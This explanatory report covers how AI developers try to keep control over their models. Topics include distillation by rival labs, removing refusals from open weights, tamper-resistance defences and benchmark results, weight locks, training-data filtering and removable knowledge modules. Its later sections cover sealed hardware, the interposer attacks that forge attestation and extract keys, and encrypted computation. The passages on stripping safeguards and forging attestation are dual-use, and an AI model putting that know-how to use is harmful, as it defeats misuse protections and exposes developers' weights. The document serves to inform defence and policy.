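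The cut also applies only to new answers. Anthropic can't recall the exchanges its rivals have already saved, and those rivals can reuse them to train every future model. Some of those exchanges are for sale. SenseTime, another of the seven companies in the September report, bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from outside vendors. If a company distils Claude and then releases the resulting model's weights, everyone else can get much of the benefit without sending Claude any requests.

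One company's safeguards can also push rivals to copy another company's model instead. Zhipu stopped trying to copy Fable's cybersecurity skills after Anthropic's safeguards got in the way. Its staff switched to the older Opus 4.6 and to another American company's leading model because they judged the safeguards there to be weaker.

Still, a large cut is worth having if it lasts, because old answers lose commercial value as models improve. A student trained on last year's answers mostly learns what last year's teacher could do. MiniMax moved to the new Claude model within a day, which suggests that it also valued newer answers more. If a provider can protect each new model for its first six months, it may keep much of its lead, just as game publishers earn most of their money before anyone cracks their copy protection.

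The danger Anthropic emphasises most is that distilled models lack its safeguards against misuse in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Delay helps less with this danger, because a copied model that can help someone attack a power grid is still dangerous after a better model comes out. Anthropic has relied on access control for its most capable models. In September it reported that it had seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, neither of which it offers to the general public.

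## Can restrictions be built into the weights of a model that anyone can download?

Developers can make a built-in restriction harder to remove, but so far they can't make it permanent. The most durable method is to keep dangerous material out of the training data, but it can restrict only what a model knows.

In July 2026 Thinking Machines Lab released its first model, Inkling. Ghaffary (2026) reported that developers can download and customise its weights. Anyone who downloads them also chooses the software that runs the model.

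### Why filters are optional and refusals removable

Providers of hosted models usually add filters, separate programs that check requests and answers and block the harmful ones. In an open release, the filter is just another file in the download, and users can choose not to run it. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, call such tools valuable but "trivial" for users to disable. Tse and colleagues still recommend releasing them, because they prevent accidental misuse, deter misuse by unskilled users and give honest businesses a starting point. A hospital that offers patients a chatbot, for example, wants the filter to work.

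Refusals are harder to leave out because they are part of the weights. A developer trains the model on many harmful requests paired with refusals until it declines similar ones. This training changes what the model tends to do much more than what it knows. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier research that described fine-tuning as a thin "wrapper" over abilities that remain in place. Anyone with the weights can train the model further, and nothing in the weights distinguishes the developer's training from anyone else's.

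Refusals can also disappear by accident. Tests have shown that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can weaken them, so a clinic that adapts a model to its radiology reports may make it less cautious without noticing.

Most people who want an unrestricted model can download one that someone else has already altered. Casper's team counted thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned to disable their safeguards. This is another case of "break once, run everywhere", since one skilled team can remove the refusals and publish the result for people who couldn't do it themselves.

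### How much protection does a lock add?

If every lock can be broken with enough effort, the useful measure is cost. The yardstick is the cost of restoring a forbidden ability in the released model (R), compared with the cost of getting the same ability elsewhere (E). "Elsewhere" might mean another open model, a hired expert or a library. Someone who wants the ability will take the cheaper route:

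cost to the misuser = the smaller of R and E

Suppose restoring an ability costs $100 if the model has no lock, and the next-best route costs $20,000. All figures in this example are invented.

| Lock | Cost of restoring the ability | Cheapest route | Cost added by the lock |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100 | $100 | – |
| Weak | $2,000 | $2,000 | $1,900 |
| Strong | $20,000 | $20,000 | $19,900 |
| Very strong | $1,000,000 | $20,000 | $19,900 |

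The very strong lock adds no more protection than the strong one because the misuser bypasses it. If another company releases an equally capable model that costs $500 to misuse, each of the three locks adds only $400 to the misuser's cost.

Besides money, misusers may need time, rare skills or hard-to-find data to unlock a model. Since one person can publish an unlocked model for everyone, a developer should estimate R for the most capable people who might do so, not for a typical user.

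Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes how the company applied this kind of comparison to Inkling. It ran its own tests and gave four outside organisations early access. It also trained versions of the model to comply with harmful requests, because it did not regard refusals as a durable safeguard. Even these versions gave no help with weapons or cyberattacks beyond what people could get from models already available for download. The company concluded that the release was unlikely to add material risk.

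This is a sensible test for a single release, but the baseline rises as more dangerous models come out. Tse and colleagues warn that small increases in risk can add up over successive releases that each look acceptable. If ten models in a row are each 10% more dangerous than the last, developers that compare their model only with the newest rival would approve all ten, even though the tenth is about 2.6 times as dangerous as the model they started from.

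### Training a model to resist tampering

One family of methods tries to prepare the weights for later tampering. In 2024 Tamirisa and colleagues published an influential example, known as TAR. During training, the developer repeatedly simulates an attack on the model, checks how the altered model behaves, and then adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would do less damage. In simplified form, the training tries to reduce this sum:

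loss = ordinary loss(θ) + λ × harm(attack(θ))

Here θ stands for the weights and attack(θ) for the weights after the simulated tampering. The first term keeps the model useful, the second keeps it safe after an attack, and λ sets the balance between them.

Simulated attacks may not match real ones, because the developer has to choose them before release, while a real attacker can study the finished model and try something else. Casper's team found that inventors of defences often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps or examples of hostile training, but in independent tests the best methods lasted only several hundred steps.

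In *A Few Steps Further* (May 2026), Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues found that current defences mostly delay the loss of safeguards and don't reliably prevent it when training continues. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (May 2026), Kuo, Smith and Yadav found that defences built to resist further training can also fail against simpler attacks that involve no training.

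Other methods try to make further training slow or self-defeating. Training moves the weights in small steps, like a walker going downhill in fog. If the ground curves 10,000 times more sharply in one direction than in another, the walker has to take tiny steps to avoid overshooting in the steep direction, and so makes hardly any progress in the gentler one. In a simple mathematical version of this problem, halving the remaining distance takes about 3,500 steps instead of one. A developer can rearrange a model's weights to create such terrain without changing the model's answers.

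Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, developed a method of this kind called SpecDef. They proved that it slows training when nobody is trying to get around it. They also proved that an attacker who knows enough can overcome a broad class of such methods, including SpecDef, by enlarging the model to restore the original training speed. The resources needed grow only in proportion to the model's size, so anyone who can train the model at all probably has enough. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues concluded that future defences must do something other than slow training down.

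*Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) aims to stop a released model from later learning one chosen ability while keeping it useful for everything else. Most earlier methods are meant to preserve refusals in general. The narrower target may be easier to defend, but the developer has to know in advance which ability to block.

### What happened when researchers tested 21 models

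Until recently, each team tested its defence with its own attacks and scoring. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models against the same nine kinds of tampering. Two were harmless fine-tuning of the sort a business might do, and the other seven were deliberate attempts to get harmful answers. Five of the models were versions of Meta's Llama 3 with defences added by other researchers.

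They scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, giving high marks only to answers that were compliant, specific and convincing. For each model and each kind of tampering, they tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result among those that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by no more than a tenth. This limit matters because tampering can ruin a model. Without it, one model became very compliant, but its knowledge score fell from 59% to 18%, so its harmful answers may have been of little use.

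Each of the 21 models scored above 0.74 under at least one kind of tampering. Undefended models with 7 to 8 billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90. The table compares two of the defended versions of Llama 3 with the original.

| Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters | Knowledge score before tampering | Worst harm score after tampering |
|---|---|---|
| No added defence | About 45% | 0.88 |
| CRL | About 45% | 0.87 |
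| TAR | About 18% | 0.76 |

TAR lowered the worst score the most, but the defended model had lost more than half its knowledge score before anyone tampered with it. Most of that loss came from wrong answers, though some came from answers in the wrong format. Few developers would release a model this damaged, and few users would choose it over an undefended one. CRL, which tries to disrupt the model's internal handling of harmful requests, did little against deliberate attacks. It helped against harmless fine-tuning, after which the average harm score was 0.26 instead of 0.35.

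The defences looked better against a much weaker attack. After Hossain's team tuned a defence called Booster for that attack, it cut the harm score from 0.56 to 0.07 on one model, but only to 0.41 on another. Against the full-strength attack, scores stayed at 0.82 or above. Such defences may therefore be useful against carelessness or half-hearted misuse, even though they fail against a determined attacker.

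Most of the tested models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters. But in shorter tests, two larger models, with 32 billion and 70 billion parameters, were about as easy to tamper with. The benchmark also covered only defences that try to make a model keep refusing. It did not include models that had never learned the dangerous material.

### Locking the weights with a key

A developer might want to give some people full use of a model and others partial use or none. The simplest way to do this is a licence check, in which the software requires a valid code before it loads the model. But the check is part of the software, so a user can avoid it, as with a filter, by loading the same weights in a different program.

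Another approach puts the lock into the weights. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025) explains the usual design. The developer finds a small set of weights on which the model depends heavily and changes them enough to make the model unusable. The key is a list of the positions and original values of these weights. An authorised user restores the values to make the model work again.

This amounts to publishing an incomplete model and controlling who gets the missing piece. It can work well until the developer hands over the key, but then the copy problem returns. If customers share a key, one leak unlocks every copy already downloaded, and unlike a television company, the developer can't switch those copies to a new key. Someone without the key might also try to repair the model by training it, since nearly all its weights are still correct, so the lock is weak if either getting the key or retraining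 the model is easy.

*Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (2026) proposes a version in which everyone downloads the same weights and can use the model's general abilities without the key. The key describes how to rearrange a small part of the weights, which unlocks further abilities for authorised users. A password typed into the prompt would be weaker, because people can often bring out the hidden behaviour without the password by using good examples or further training.

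Even if the key stays perfectly secret, a capable team may be able to train the public version to perform the restricted skill. If that costs less than getting the skill elsewhere, the lock adds only the cost of the training. Developers can also encrypt the weights so that only sealed hardware can read them, but then the model is no longer one that anyone can download and run.

### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

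All the locks described so far try to restrict an ability that the model already has. A developer can instead try to keep the model from acquiring it in the first place. O'Brien's team tested this with knowledge related to biological weapons, using fairly harmless facts in place of dangerous ones. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, using the full collection of text for some and a filtered version for others.

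A list of keywords flagged about 8% of the documents used in the main phase of training. The strictest filter discarded every flagged document. In a less strict version, a small AI classifier checked the flagged documents in the final phase and put back those it judged harmless. This two-stage filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. The filtered models knew much less about the stand-in subject, with no measurable loss in their other abilities.

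The team then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as models whose developers had tried to suppress the knowledge after training. Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not give the filtered models the knowledge either, though it quickly undid another defence.

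The result is less impressive when measured in money. The hostile training took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, which would cost about $100 if each chip rents for $3 an hour. Casper's team likewise notes that even thousands of training steps may cost only tens of dollars.

For an attacker, data may be a bigger obstacle than computing power. O'Brien and colleagues used a ready-made collection of 24,453 documents, which, together with its tests, had cost its creators over $200,000 to produce. They estimate that assembling good material could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and require expert help, and dangerous material may be even harder to find. If so, filtering makes misuse expensive because experts and documents are scarce, and it protects much less where good training material is easy to get.

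Filtering is also less effective when the user supplies the missing facts. O'Brien's team wrote 1,000 questions based on the summaries of biology papers. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the relevant summary, since they could still read and reason. Adding a second defence, which disrupted the model's handling of the subject, prevented this at first. But no combination of defences withstood an attack that used both further training and supplied documents.

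The gap may be less serious than it sounds, because someone who already has the right document can read it without the model. A model that can search the web is a harder case. But experts search technical literature much better than beginners, so a model that knows nothing about a subject may also search its literature badly. Casper and colleagues say that, as far as they know, nobody has tested this directly in large models.

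The researchers gave some models false information about the subject, expecting this to protect them better than ignorance would. This had no clear benefit over filtering alone, and it often raised the models' scores on the stand-in questions. The researchers suspect that even false biology made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better on multiple-choice tests.

### Which abilities can filtering remove?

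Filtering seems to work best for specific facts that appear in a limited number of documents. It doesn't reliably stop a model from being rude or trying to comply with harmful requests, because neither requires special knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly finds filtering more effective for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviours.

Filtering can enforce only some of the restrictions a developer might want. A company can try to remove knowledge of dangerous viruses, but it can't filter out "military use" or "training of rivals", because these depend on a user's purpose. An army and a delivery company may want the same route-planning skills. Offensive and defensive cybersecurity overlap heavily, so a filter that makes a model worse at attacking computers may also make it worse at protecting them.

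Filtering has had mixed results for other developers. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data of Anthropic models. This cut the models' accuracy on a test of harmful abilities by 33%, measured relative to random guessing, and left useful abilities intact. But Casper's survey cites a study that found filtering ineffective in gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. The survey suggests that the details of the filter matter, and developers rarely publish enough of them to allow comparison.

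It is also unclear whether filtering will keep working as models improve. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removed individual tokens instead of whole documents and found that filtering became more effective as models grew. But it warns that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses, or from a few included in the prompt. Thinking Machines raises the possibility that a model with strong general reasoning might work out what the filter removed. This may be less of a risk in biology, because much biological knowledge comes from experiments whose results nobody can deduce by reasoning alone.

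### Storing dangerous knowledge in removable parts

Filtering leaves the public version of a model without knowledge that vetted researchers may need. Training a separate model for each group would be very expensive. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) introduces GRAM, a method that produces several versions from one training run.

GRAM adds a small module to the model for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on virology, for example, the method changes the virology module more often than the rest of the model, so most of the new knowledge collects there. The developer can later delete the module and most of the knowledge with it. With four modules, the developer can make 16 versions of the model by choosing which modules to keep.

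Roland's team tested this on an 800-million-parameter model with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code. Deleting modules worked nearly as well as never training on those subjects, and the knowledge was similarly hard to restore. An older method, meant to remove knowledge from a model after training, did much worse, and further training restored nearly all of that knowledge. When half the training data had no subject labels, GRAM removed knowledge more thoroughly than filtering the data did, because knowledge from text that a filter missed could still end up mainly in the right module.

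Before an open-weight release, the developer would have to delete the model's sensitive modules. Switching them off is enough when the model runs on the provider's own servers, but anyone who downloaded the modules could switch them back on.

The largest model in these experiments had 5 billion parameters, and Anthropic, which supported the research, has not used the method in its Claude models. The experiments measured how well a model predicts text, not whether it can help someone carry out a dangerous task. Removing a module set larger models back further, relative to complete models of the same size, but they were still better at the removed subject than smaller ones. For preventing misuse, a model's absolute ability matters more than its relative loss, since it determines how much help the model can give.

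### What remains unsolved?

A survey that Casper and colleagues published in March 2026 lists 16 open problems, including how to filter data in many languages, how to test thousands of modified models, and how to stop a model from using harmful information that it finds elsewhere. The most fundamental is whether developers can build in enough tamper resistance to create a meaningful barrier. According to the survey, enough training on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can at best make undoing them "sufficiently onerous".

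Developers have also published little evidence about their own models. The survey identified only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it against hostile fine-tuning before release. Thinking Machines has since reported such tests for Inkling. Without them, a developer can't estimate R and so can't know how effective its safeguards are.

Some of the research in the survey aims to detect misuse rather than prevent it. Developers can put a hidden mark in the weights, and researchers can sometimes work out from the weights alone which original model a modified one came from. Tse and colleagues note that people can defeat both techniques with some effort. The techniques could help developers show that a company's product is based on their model, but they don't reveal what someone does with a model on a private computer.

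### Is it still worth releasing weights, and still worth locking them?

Open release has large benefits, and many depend on the developer's lack of control, which also makes restrictions hard to enforce. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own computers, so patient records can stay in the building. Speakers of less common languages can adapt a model to their language when its developer has not. Researchers can examine the weights directly, which is how they learned that refusals are shallow.

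An industry letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), makes a broader case, arguing for competition, lower costs and less dependence on a few providers. It concedes that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control", but says defenders need models as capable as those that attackers use. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, reports that 235 companies signed the letter, including Nvidia, Amazon and, later, OpenAI, and reads it as an attempt to prevent government limits on open models. Many of the signatories sell chips, computing or services that open models make more valuable. Their point about defenders is still good, though it is strongest where defenders can act quickly. A software company may repair a flaw within days, but developing a new vaccine takes much longer.

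A restriction that experts can remove may still be worthwhile, because many people who might misuse a model have little skill, money or patience, and the largest models need expensive hardware even to run. The added difficulty can also delay misuse, as copy protection delays piracy of PC games, but only until someone publishes an unlocked version. Filtering currently looks like the best value because it adds little to the cost of training and does little visible harm to the rest of the model. A defence like TAR, which removes more than half of a model's measured knowledge for honest users too, is much harder to justify.

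Developers can also delay giving up control. When the Chinese company Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in 2026, it cited the risk of misuse and let vetted security partners test the model first. It then offered wider access through its own service and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Thinking Machines suggests a further stage in which customers can fine-tune a model that stays on the provider's servers.

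## Can sealed hardware or cryptography enforce the owner's rules on someone else's machine?

Sealed hardware can enforce an owner's rules on someone else's machine as long as nobody with physical access to the machine attacks it. In 2025 researchers carried out such attacks with equipment that cost from under 50 euros to about 1,000 dollars. Cryptography can protect data even from someone who physically tampers with the machine, but it makes a language model run thousands of times slower.

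The sealed hardware is an area of the processor called a trusted execution environment (TEE). Schneier (2025) explains in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that a TEE separates the roles of the cloud company that runs the chip, the maker, such as Intel, that secures it, and the customer who controls the data. Intel's SGX seals off a single program, while its newer TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP seal off a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system.

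### The ideal case

Suppose an AI company installs its model on a server that a hospital owns. The hospital may use the model but not copy its weights or fine-tune it. If everything works, the handover goes like this:

1. The company encrypts the weights and sends them to the hospital. Without the key, the file is useless.
2. The server starts a sealed virtual machine with the company's software. The processor encrypts that machine's memory with keys the server's operating system never receives, and computes a fingerprint of the software it has loaded.
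3. The processor signs a report containing the fingerprint and the version of its own firmware, the built-in software that runs the chip. This is **remote attestation**. The signing key comes from a secret inside the chip.
4. The company checks that the chip maker vouches for the signing key and that the fingerprint matches the software it approved. The graphics processor that will run the model supplies a similar report.
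5. The company sends the decryption key over an encrypted connection that ends inside the sealed area.
6. The sealed software decrypts the weights, answers requests and applies the company's rules, such as a daily limit or an end date.

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes much the same sequence for Nvidia's current chips, which also encrypt the links between processors. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey, cites measurements showing that suitable workloads run at close to normal speed with this protection. In October 2026 Nvidia launched a product that lets developers of leading models run them on dedicated servers belonging to cloud companies or other businesses while protecting both the model and the data, according to 新浪网's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026).

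The same steps work in the other direction, when a hospital sends records to a scheduling company. The rule "for scheduling only" becomes "only this scheduling program may read the records", which a machine can check. Deletion is also easier if the key exists only inside the sealed area, because the program can destroy the key and make every scrambled copy unreadable, including those on forgotten backup disks. The hardware and the approved program would then enforce rules that had been only promises, provided both work as intended.

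### What does the owner have to trust?

| Step | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Sending the encrypted file | The cipher is sound and the owner has not leaked the key |
| Starting the sealed machine | The chip maker designed the processor and its firmware correctly |
| Signing the report | Nobody has extracted a signing key from this chip or any other that the owner would accept |
| Checking the report | The owner's list of approved software and firmware is up to date |
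| Sending the key | The connection ends at the machine the owner checked |
| Applying the rules | The approved program has no serious bugs, and its clock and counters are right |

An AI model usually needs two chips, so the owner has to trust two makers. *When Agents Handle Secrets* notes that Nvidia's protection depends on a sealed Intel or AMD processor beside it. *CloakLM* (2026) reports that the weights are stored unencrypted in the graphics processor's memory because decrypting them at every step would take too long. The chip only controls which programs may read them. That memory is in the same package as the graphics processor, which makes it much harder to tap than an ordinary memory module.

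Attestation identifies the code but doesn't show that it can be trusted. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post by an employee of Ritual, a company that uses TEEs, cites Google's cloud as an example. Google publishes the firmware that starts its sealed machines, so customers can confirm that the right file is running. But Google has not published the source code, so finding out what the file does would take reverse engineering.

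Updates cause a different problem. Intel's *Platform Security Guidance* describes how the company releases repaired components and lets owners use attestation to check that a machine has them. A dishonest host would rather run the old, flawed version and report the new one. AMD tried to prevent this by giving each firmware version its own signing secret, linked in a chain:

secret(version − 1) = hash(secret(version))

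A hash is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse, so someone who breaks firmware version 5 can work out the secrets for earlier versions but not for version 6. The chain starts from a root secret in the chip. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) extracted that root from AMD's Milan server processors using software alone. They could then forge reports for any firmware version, including one that fixes the flaws they used. Milan is the oldest generation with this protection, but owners who still accept its reports can't tell whether a chip has those fixes.

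*Mior* (2026) describes another attack on AMD's system that needs no extra hardware. Malicious software on the host redirects some of the security processor's memory traffic to a device the attacker controls, so important protections never start. The host can then read the sealed memory or forge reports.

Even a genuine attestation report can mislead an owner about where the key is going. Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden led a study of connections that combine attestation with ordinary web encryption. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that an attacker could redirect such a connection to a compromised machine after the customer had checked a legitimate one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation report to the connection, and none prevented this.

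A sealed program also depends on its host for storage. Suppose a program may read a record only five times and saves the count in an encrypted file. The host can't read the file, but it can replace it with yesterday's copy, and the program will resume from the old count. The usual remedy is to keep the count on the owner's server, so the program must be able to contact the owner. The host can also switch the machine off. *PAL*M* (2026), a design for attesting facts about AI models, doesn't guarantee against such interruptions, and neither do most other designs. An owner can withhold a key until the program reports in, but can't force it to report.

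The hospital also takes a risk, because software it can't inspect will handle patient records. It could disconnect the server from the internet to be safe, but then the AI company could no longer renew or withdraw its key.

### The attacks of 2025

Three attacks published in autumn 2025 used an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its slot. Everything the processor writes to or reads from the module passes through the board.

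| Attack | Cost | Memory | What the researchers achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Under €50 | DDR4 (older) | Read and changed memory sealed by Intel's SGX; got AMD's chip to vouch for a tampered virtual machine |
| WireTap | Up to about $1,000 | DDR4 (older) | Extracted an SGX signing key and forged reports |
| TEE.fail | Under $1,000 | DDR5 (current) | Extracted signing keys from up-to-date Intel machines; took a secret key from a virtual machine sealed by AMD |

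KU Leuven developed Battering RAM with the University of Birmingham. A team from Georgia Tech and Purdue built the WireTap interposer from second-hand electronics, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*, and much of that team later produced TEE.fail. The TEE.fail researchers write in *Poster* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) that hobbyists could build the equipment with tweezers and a simple soldering iron. WireTap took under 45 minutes and TEE.fail about 15, according to the Ritual employee's post.

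WireTap and TEE.fail exploit the fact that these processors encrypt the same data identically each time it is written to the same address. An attacker can build a dictionary by writing known values and recording their encrypted forms. Chuang and colleagues obtained Intel's key by watching the processor sign a single report. For each signature, the signing program picks a new secret random number, fills a small table, and looks up entries in an order that depends on that number. The researchers recognised each entry by its encrypted form and worked out the number from the order of the lookups. Anyone who knows this number can calculate the signing key from the finished signature.

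They defeated the protection on Nvidia's chip without breaking the chip itself. They forged the Intel report, attached a genuine Nvidia report from another computer, and passed both checks while running AI workloads with no protection. If the AI company in the example had relied on those checks, it would have sent its key to the attacker.

Battering RAM exploits a different weakness by changing addresses on their way to memory, so that two of them lead to the same place. An attacker can then put old encrypted data where new data should be. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) explains that the processor decrypts this data as usual because it never checks whether someone has moved it.

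### Why do the makers exclude physical access?

Neither Intel nor AMD treats the TEE.fail result as a flaw it has to fix. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that Intel does not promise its products will resist such attacks, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no countermeasures for the same reason.

The exclusion follows from a choice between stronger security and protecting more memory. Intel's older PC version of SGX encrypted data differently at every write and could detect stale copies, but it covered at most 512 megabytes. Chuang and colleagues explain that Intel gave up those features to protect up to a terabyte on servers. A server moves hundreds of gigabytes a second to and from memory, and extra checks on all of it would slow the machine down. The risk also seemed small, since earlier work had put the cost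 of tapping a server's memory at around $170,000.

The exclusion is reasonable for a company renting a server in a large data centre. The main dangers there are other customers, intruders and curious administrators, who all attack through software. Someone with an interposer would have to get past guards and biometric locks, open a running server and leave unnoticed.

In the hospital example, the AI company doesn't trust the hospital, which owns the building. The hospital can open the server at any hour, attack it as often as it likes and buy a second one to practise on. The makers' guarantee therefore excludes the attack that matters most to the AI company, which is in much the same situation as a film studio selling DVD players. A real hospital has little reason to steal a model and a lot to lose in court, but a rival AI company might accept the legal risk and spend $1,000 to get weights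 that cost hundreds of millions to train.

### How does one stolen key weaken the whole system?

A thief who extracts the signing key from one Intel processor can sign reports for sealed machines that don't exist. Each processor has its own key, but owners usually accept a report signed with any genuine chip's key and can't tell if that key has been stolen. Keysight therefore classes the attack as "break once, run everywhere", since one stolen key lets the thief obtain decryption keys from owners anywhere.

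The harm from a compromised node depends on who may run one. Some blockchain networks let strangers run nodes at home as long as their processors pass attestation. One of these, Secret, kept a single master key inside the sealed area of every node. Chuang and colleagues showed that breaking into one node was enough to obtain the key and read everything the network was meant to hide. Adding operators increases this risk, because any dishonest operator can leak the secret they all hold. More operators do help catch wrong results, since one honest operator running the same calculation can expose an error.

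An owner can choose to accept only listed machines in a vetted data centre. A key stolen from a server in someone's basement is then useless, because that server was never on the list. Ordinary attestation doesn't show whether a machine is in a vetted data centre. The Ritual employee could start Google's published firmware on a home computer with the right Intel processor and get a report that looked just like one from Google's cloud.

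Most networks that relied on open attestation have since changed their approach. According to the same post, every network that published a response to the attacks already had other admission rules or added them. TEE.fail targeted Flashbots' block-building software in a laboratory, and Flashbots replied that it lets operators run only in vetted cloud environments.

### What changed in 2026

Intel has formalized the list of trusted machines. Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney (2026), in *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)*, propose a signed statement that a particular machine belongs to a named owner, such as a cloud company. The AI company compares the identity number in this statement with the one in the attestation report before it releases a key. A statement from Intel's tool lasts five years by default, though Bronk and colleagues advise keeping the period short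 because a machine can be sold or stolen. Benny_Intel, a moderator on Intel's forum, announced the first version of a tool for producing these statements, but so far the tool only extracts the identity numbers.

*TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) offers a similar scheme that works across Intel, AMD and Arm designs and adds about five milliseconds to a check. Sakurai considers it unrealistic, as of 2026, to wait for a robust hardware fix. Intel has told researchers that it can't repair the memory encryption in existing processors with an update.

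These schemes help an owner choose a trustworthy host but don't protect the owner from an untrustworthy one. In the hospital example, the statement would correctly confirm that the server belongs to the hospital, which is the party the AI company wants to restrain.

Meanwhile, the attacks improved. In September 2026, *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) presented an interposer for current memory, built with $159 worth of parts, that makes some of the processor's writes disappear. The old data stays readable and looks current, and the paper compares encrypted memory to a locked notebook with no dates. The board deliberately causes an error so that the memory module ignores the processor's command, then blocks the warning that would reveal this to the processor.

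An attacker can use this to start a virtual machine with any software and replace its fingerprint with that of an approved program. The Intel chip then signs a report that is genuine except for the false fingerprint. This works even in TDX's stricter security mode. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) notes that earlier attacks on this kind of memory could only observe data, and had to slow the memory down. DDRop runs at full speed, takes minutes to install, and afterwards needs only software. De Meulemeester and colleagues add that the installer could be a data-centre technician, someone in the supply chain or an official with a legal order, so guarding the building doesn't remove the risk entirely.

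Chip makers are changing their products, but the changes don't solve this problem. Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* reports that Intel will concentrate on TDX, which both TEE.fail and DDRop have broken. In November AMD announced chips that resist sophisticated physical attacks, but TechPowerUp's *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems* reports that they belong to its Versal line, which is separate from its server processors. AMD can evidently design chips to resist an attacker who has physical possession of them when customers will pay for that protection.

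### Computing on locked data

**Homomorphic encryption** would remove the need to trust the chip, because the recipient calculates with scrambled data and never unscrambles it. A very simple version works for addition. Suppose two patients owe $120 and $80. The hospital adds secret numbers, 5,317 and 2,904, and sends the billing company 5,437 and 2,984. The company adds these without learning either bill and returns 8,421. The hospital subtracts its secret numbers, which total 8,221, and gets $200.

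In 2009 Craig Gentry described the first fully homomorphic scheme, which can both add and multiply encrypted numbers. These two operations are enough to build any calculation, including those in a language model. But each operation adds a little noise, which the computer has to remove regularly before it makes the result unreadable. Removing it is slow, and a model needs billions of operations for every token.

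In 2025 Moon and colleagues presented THOR, which took about ten minutes on one graphics processor to run BERT, a small language model from 2018, on 128 tokens of encrypted text. Without encryption this takes a few milliseconds, so the slowdown was roughly 100,000-fold. A 2026 system called Cachemir needed just under 100 seconds per token for Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, about 10,000 times the usual hundredth of a second. At that rate, an answer of 500 tokens would take almost 14 hours. Special chips should help. Intel demonstrated one in 2026 that ran such calculations up to 5,000 times faster than an ordinary server processor, but graphics processors already provide part of that gain.

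Computing on encrypted data is slow, and it produces an encrypted result that only the key holder can read. This works well for a hospital that wants an outside company to analyse its records and send back the answer, since no misuse by the company can reveal a patient's data. It does not work if the company's own staff need to read the answer, as a scheduler does.

A model's owner could instead give customers encrypted weights. Customers could run the model but would need the owner to decrypt each answer, which gives the owner about as much control as hosting the model. However, a customer could submit some of the encrypted weights as if they were an answer and get them back decrypted. To prevent this, the owner would need proof of how the customer produced each answer, and such proofs require still more computing.

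### Can a program keep its own secrets?

Ideally, an owner could scramble a program so that people could run it without being able to understand how it works. This is called **obfuscation**. An AI company could then publish its model together with a filter, and users could run the model and read its answers without a key from the owner, but they could not remove the filter or extract the weights.

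In 2001 Boaz Barak and six co-authors proved that no method can do this for every program. They required that whatever someone can feasibly learn from the scrambled program, they could also learn by using it as a sealed box, sending inputs and reading outputs. Their counterexample starts with two small programs that share two long random secrets, α and β:

C(x) = β if x = α, and 0 otherwise

D(P) = 1 if P(α) = β, and 0 otherwise

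C returns β when given the secret input α, and 0 otherwise. D takes a program P as its input, runs it on α and tests whether it returns β. Someone who can only send inputs to C and D will practically never guess α, so to them C looks like a program that always returns 0. D doesn't help them, because they have no program containing α and β to give it.

Someone who holds the scrambled code of C can feed it to D, which returns 1. D would return 0 if C really always returned 0, so the holder has learned something that the outsider could not. This works however C is scrambled, because D only has to run the code. Barak and his colleagues combined the two programs into one and extended the argument to cases in which the holder recovers every secret in the program.

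The theorem rules out a method that protects every program. Its counterexample is a program deliberately built to reveal its own secrets, so the theorem doesn't show that a particular useful program, such as a language model with a filter, is impossible to protect. Researchers know how to hide some simple programs well, such as one that only checks a password.

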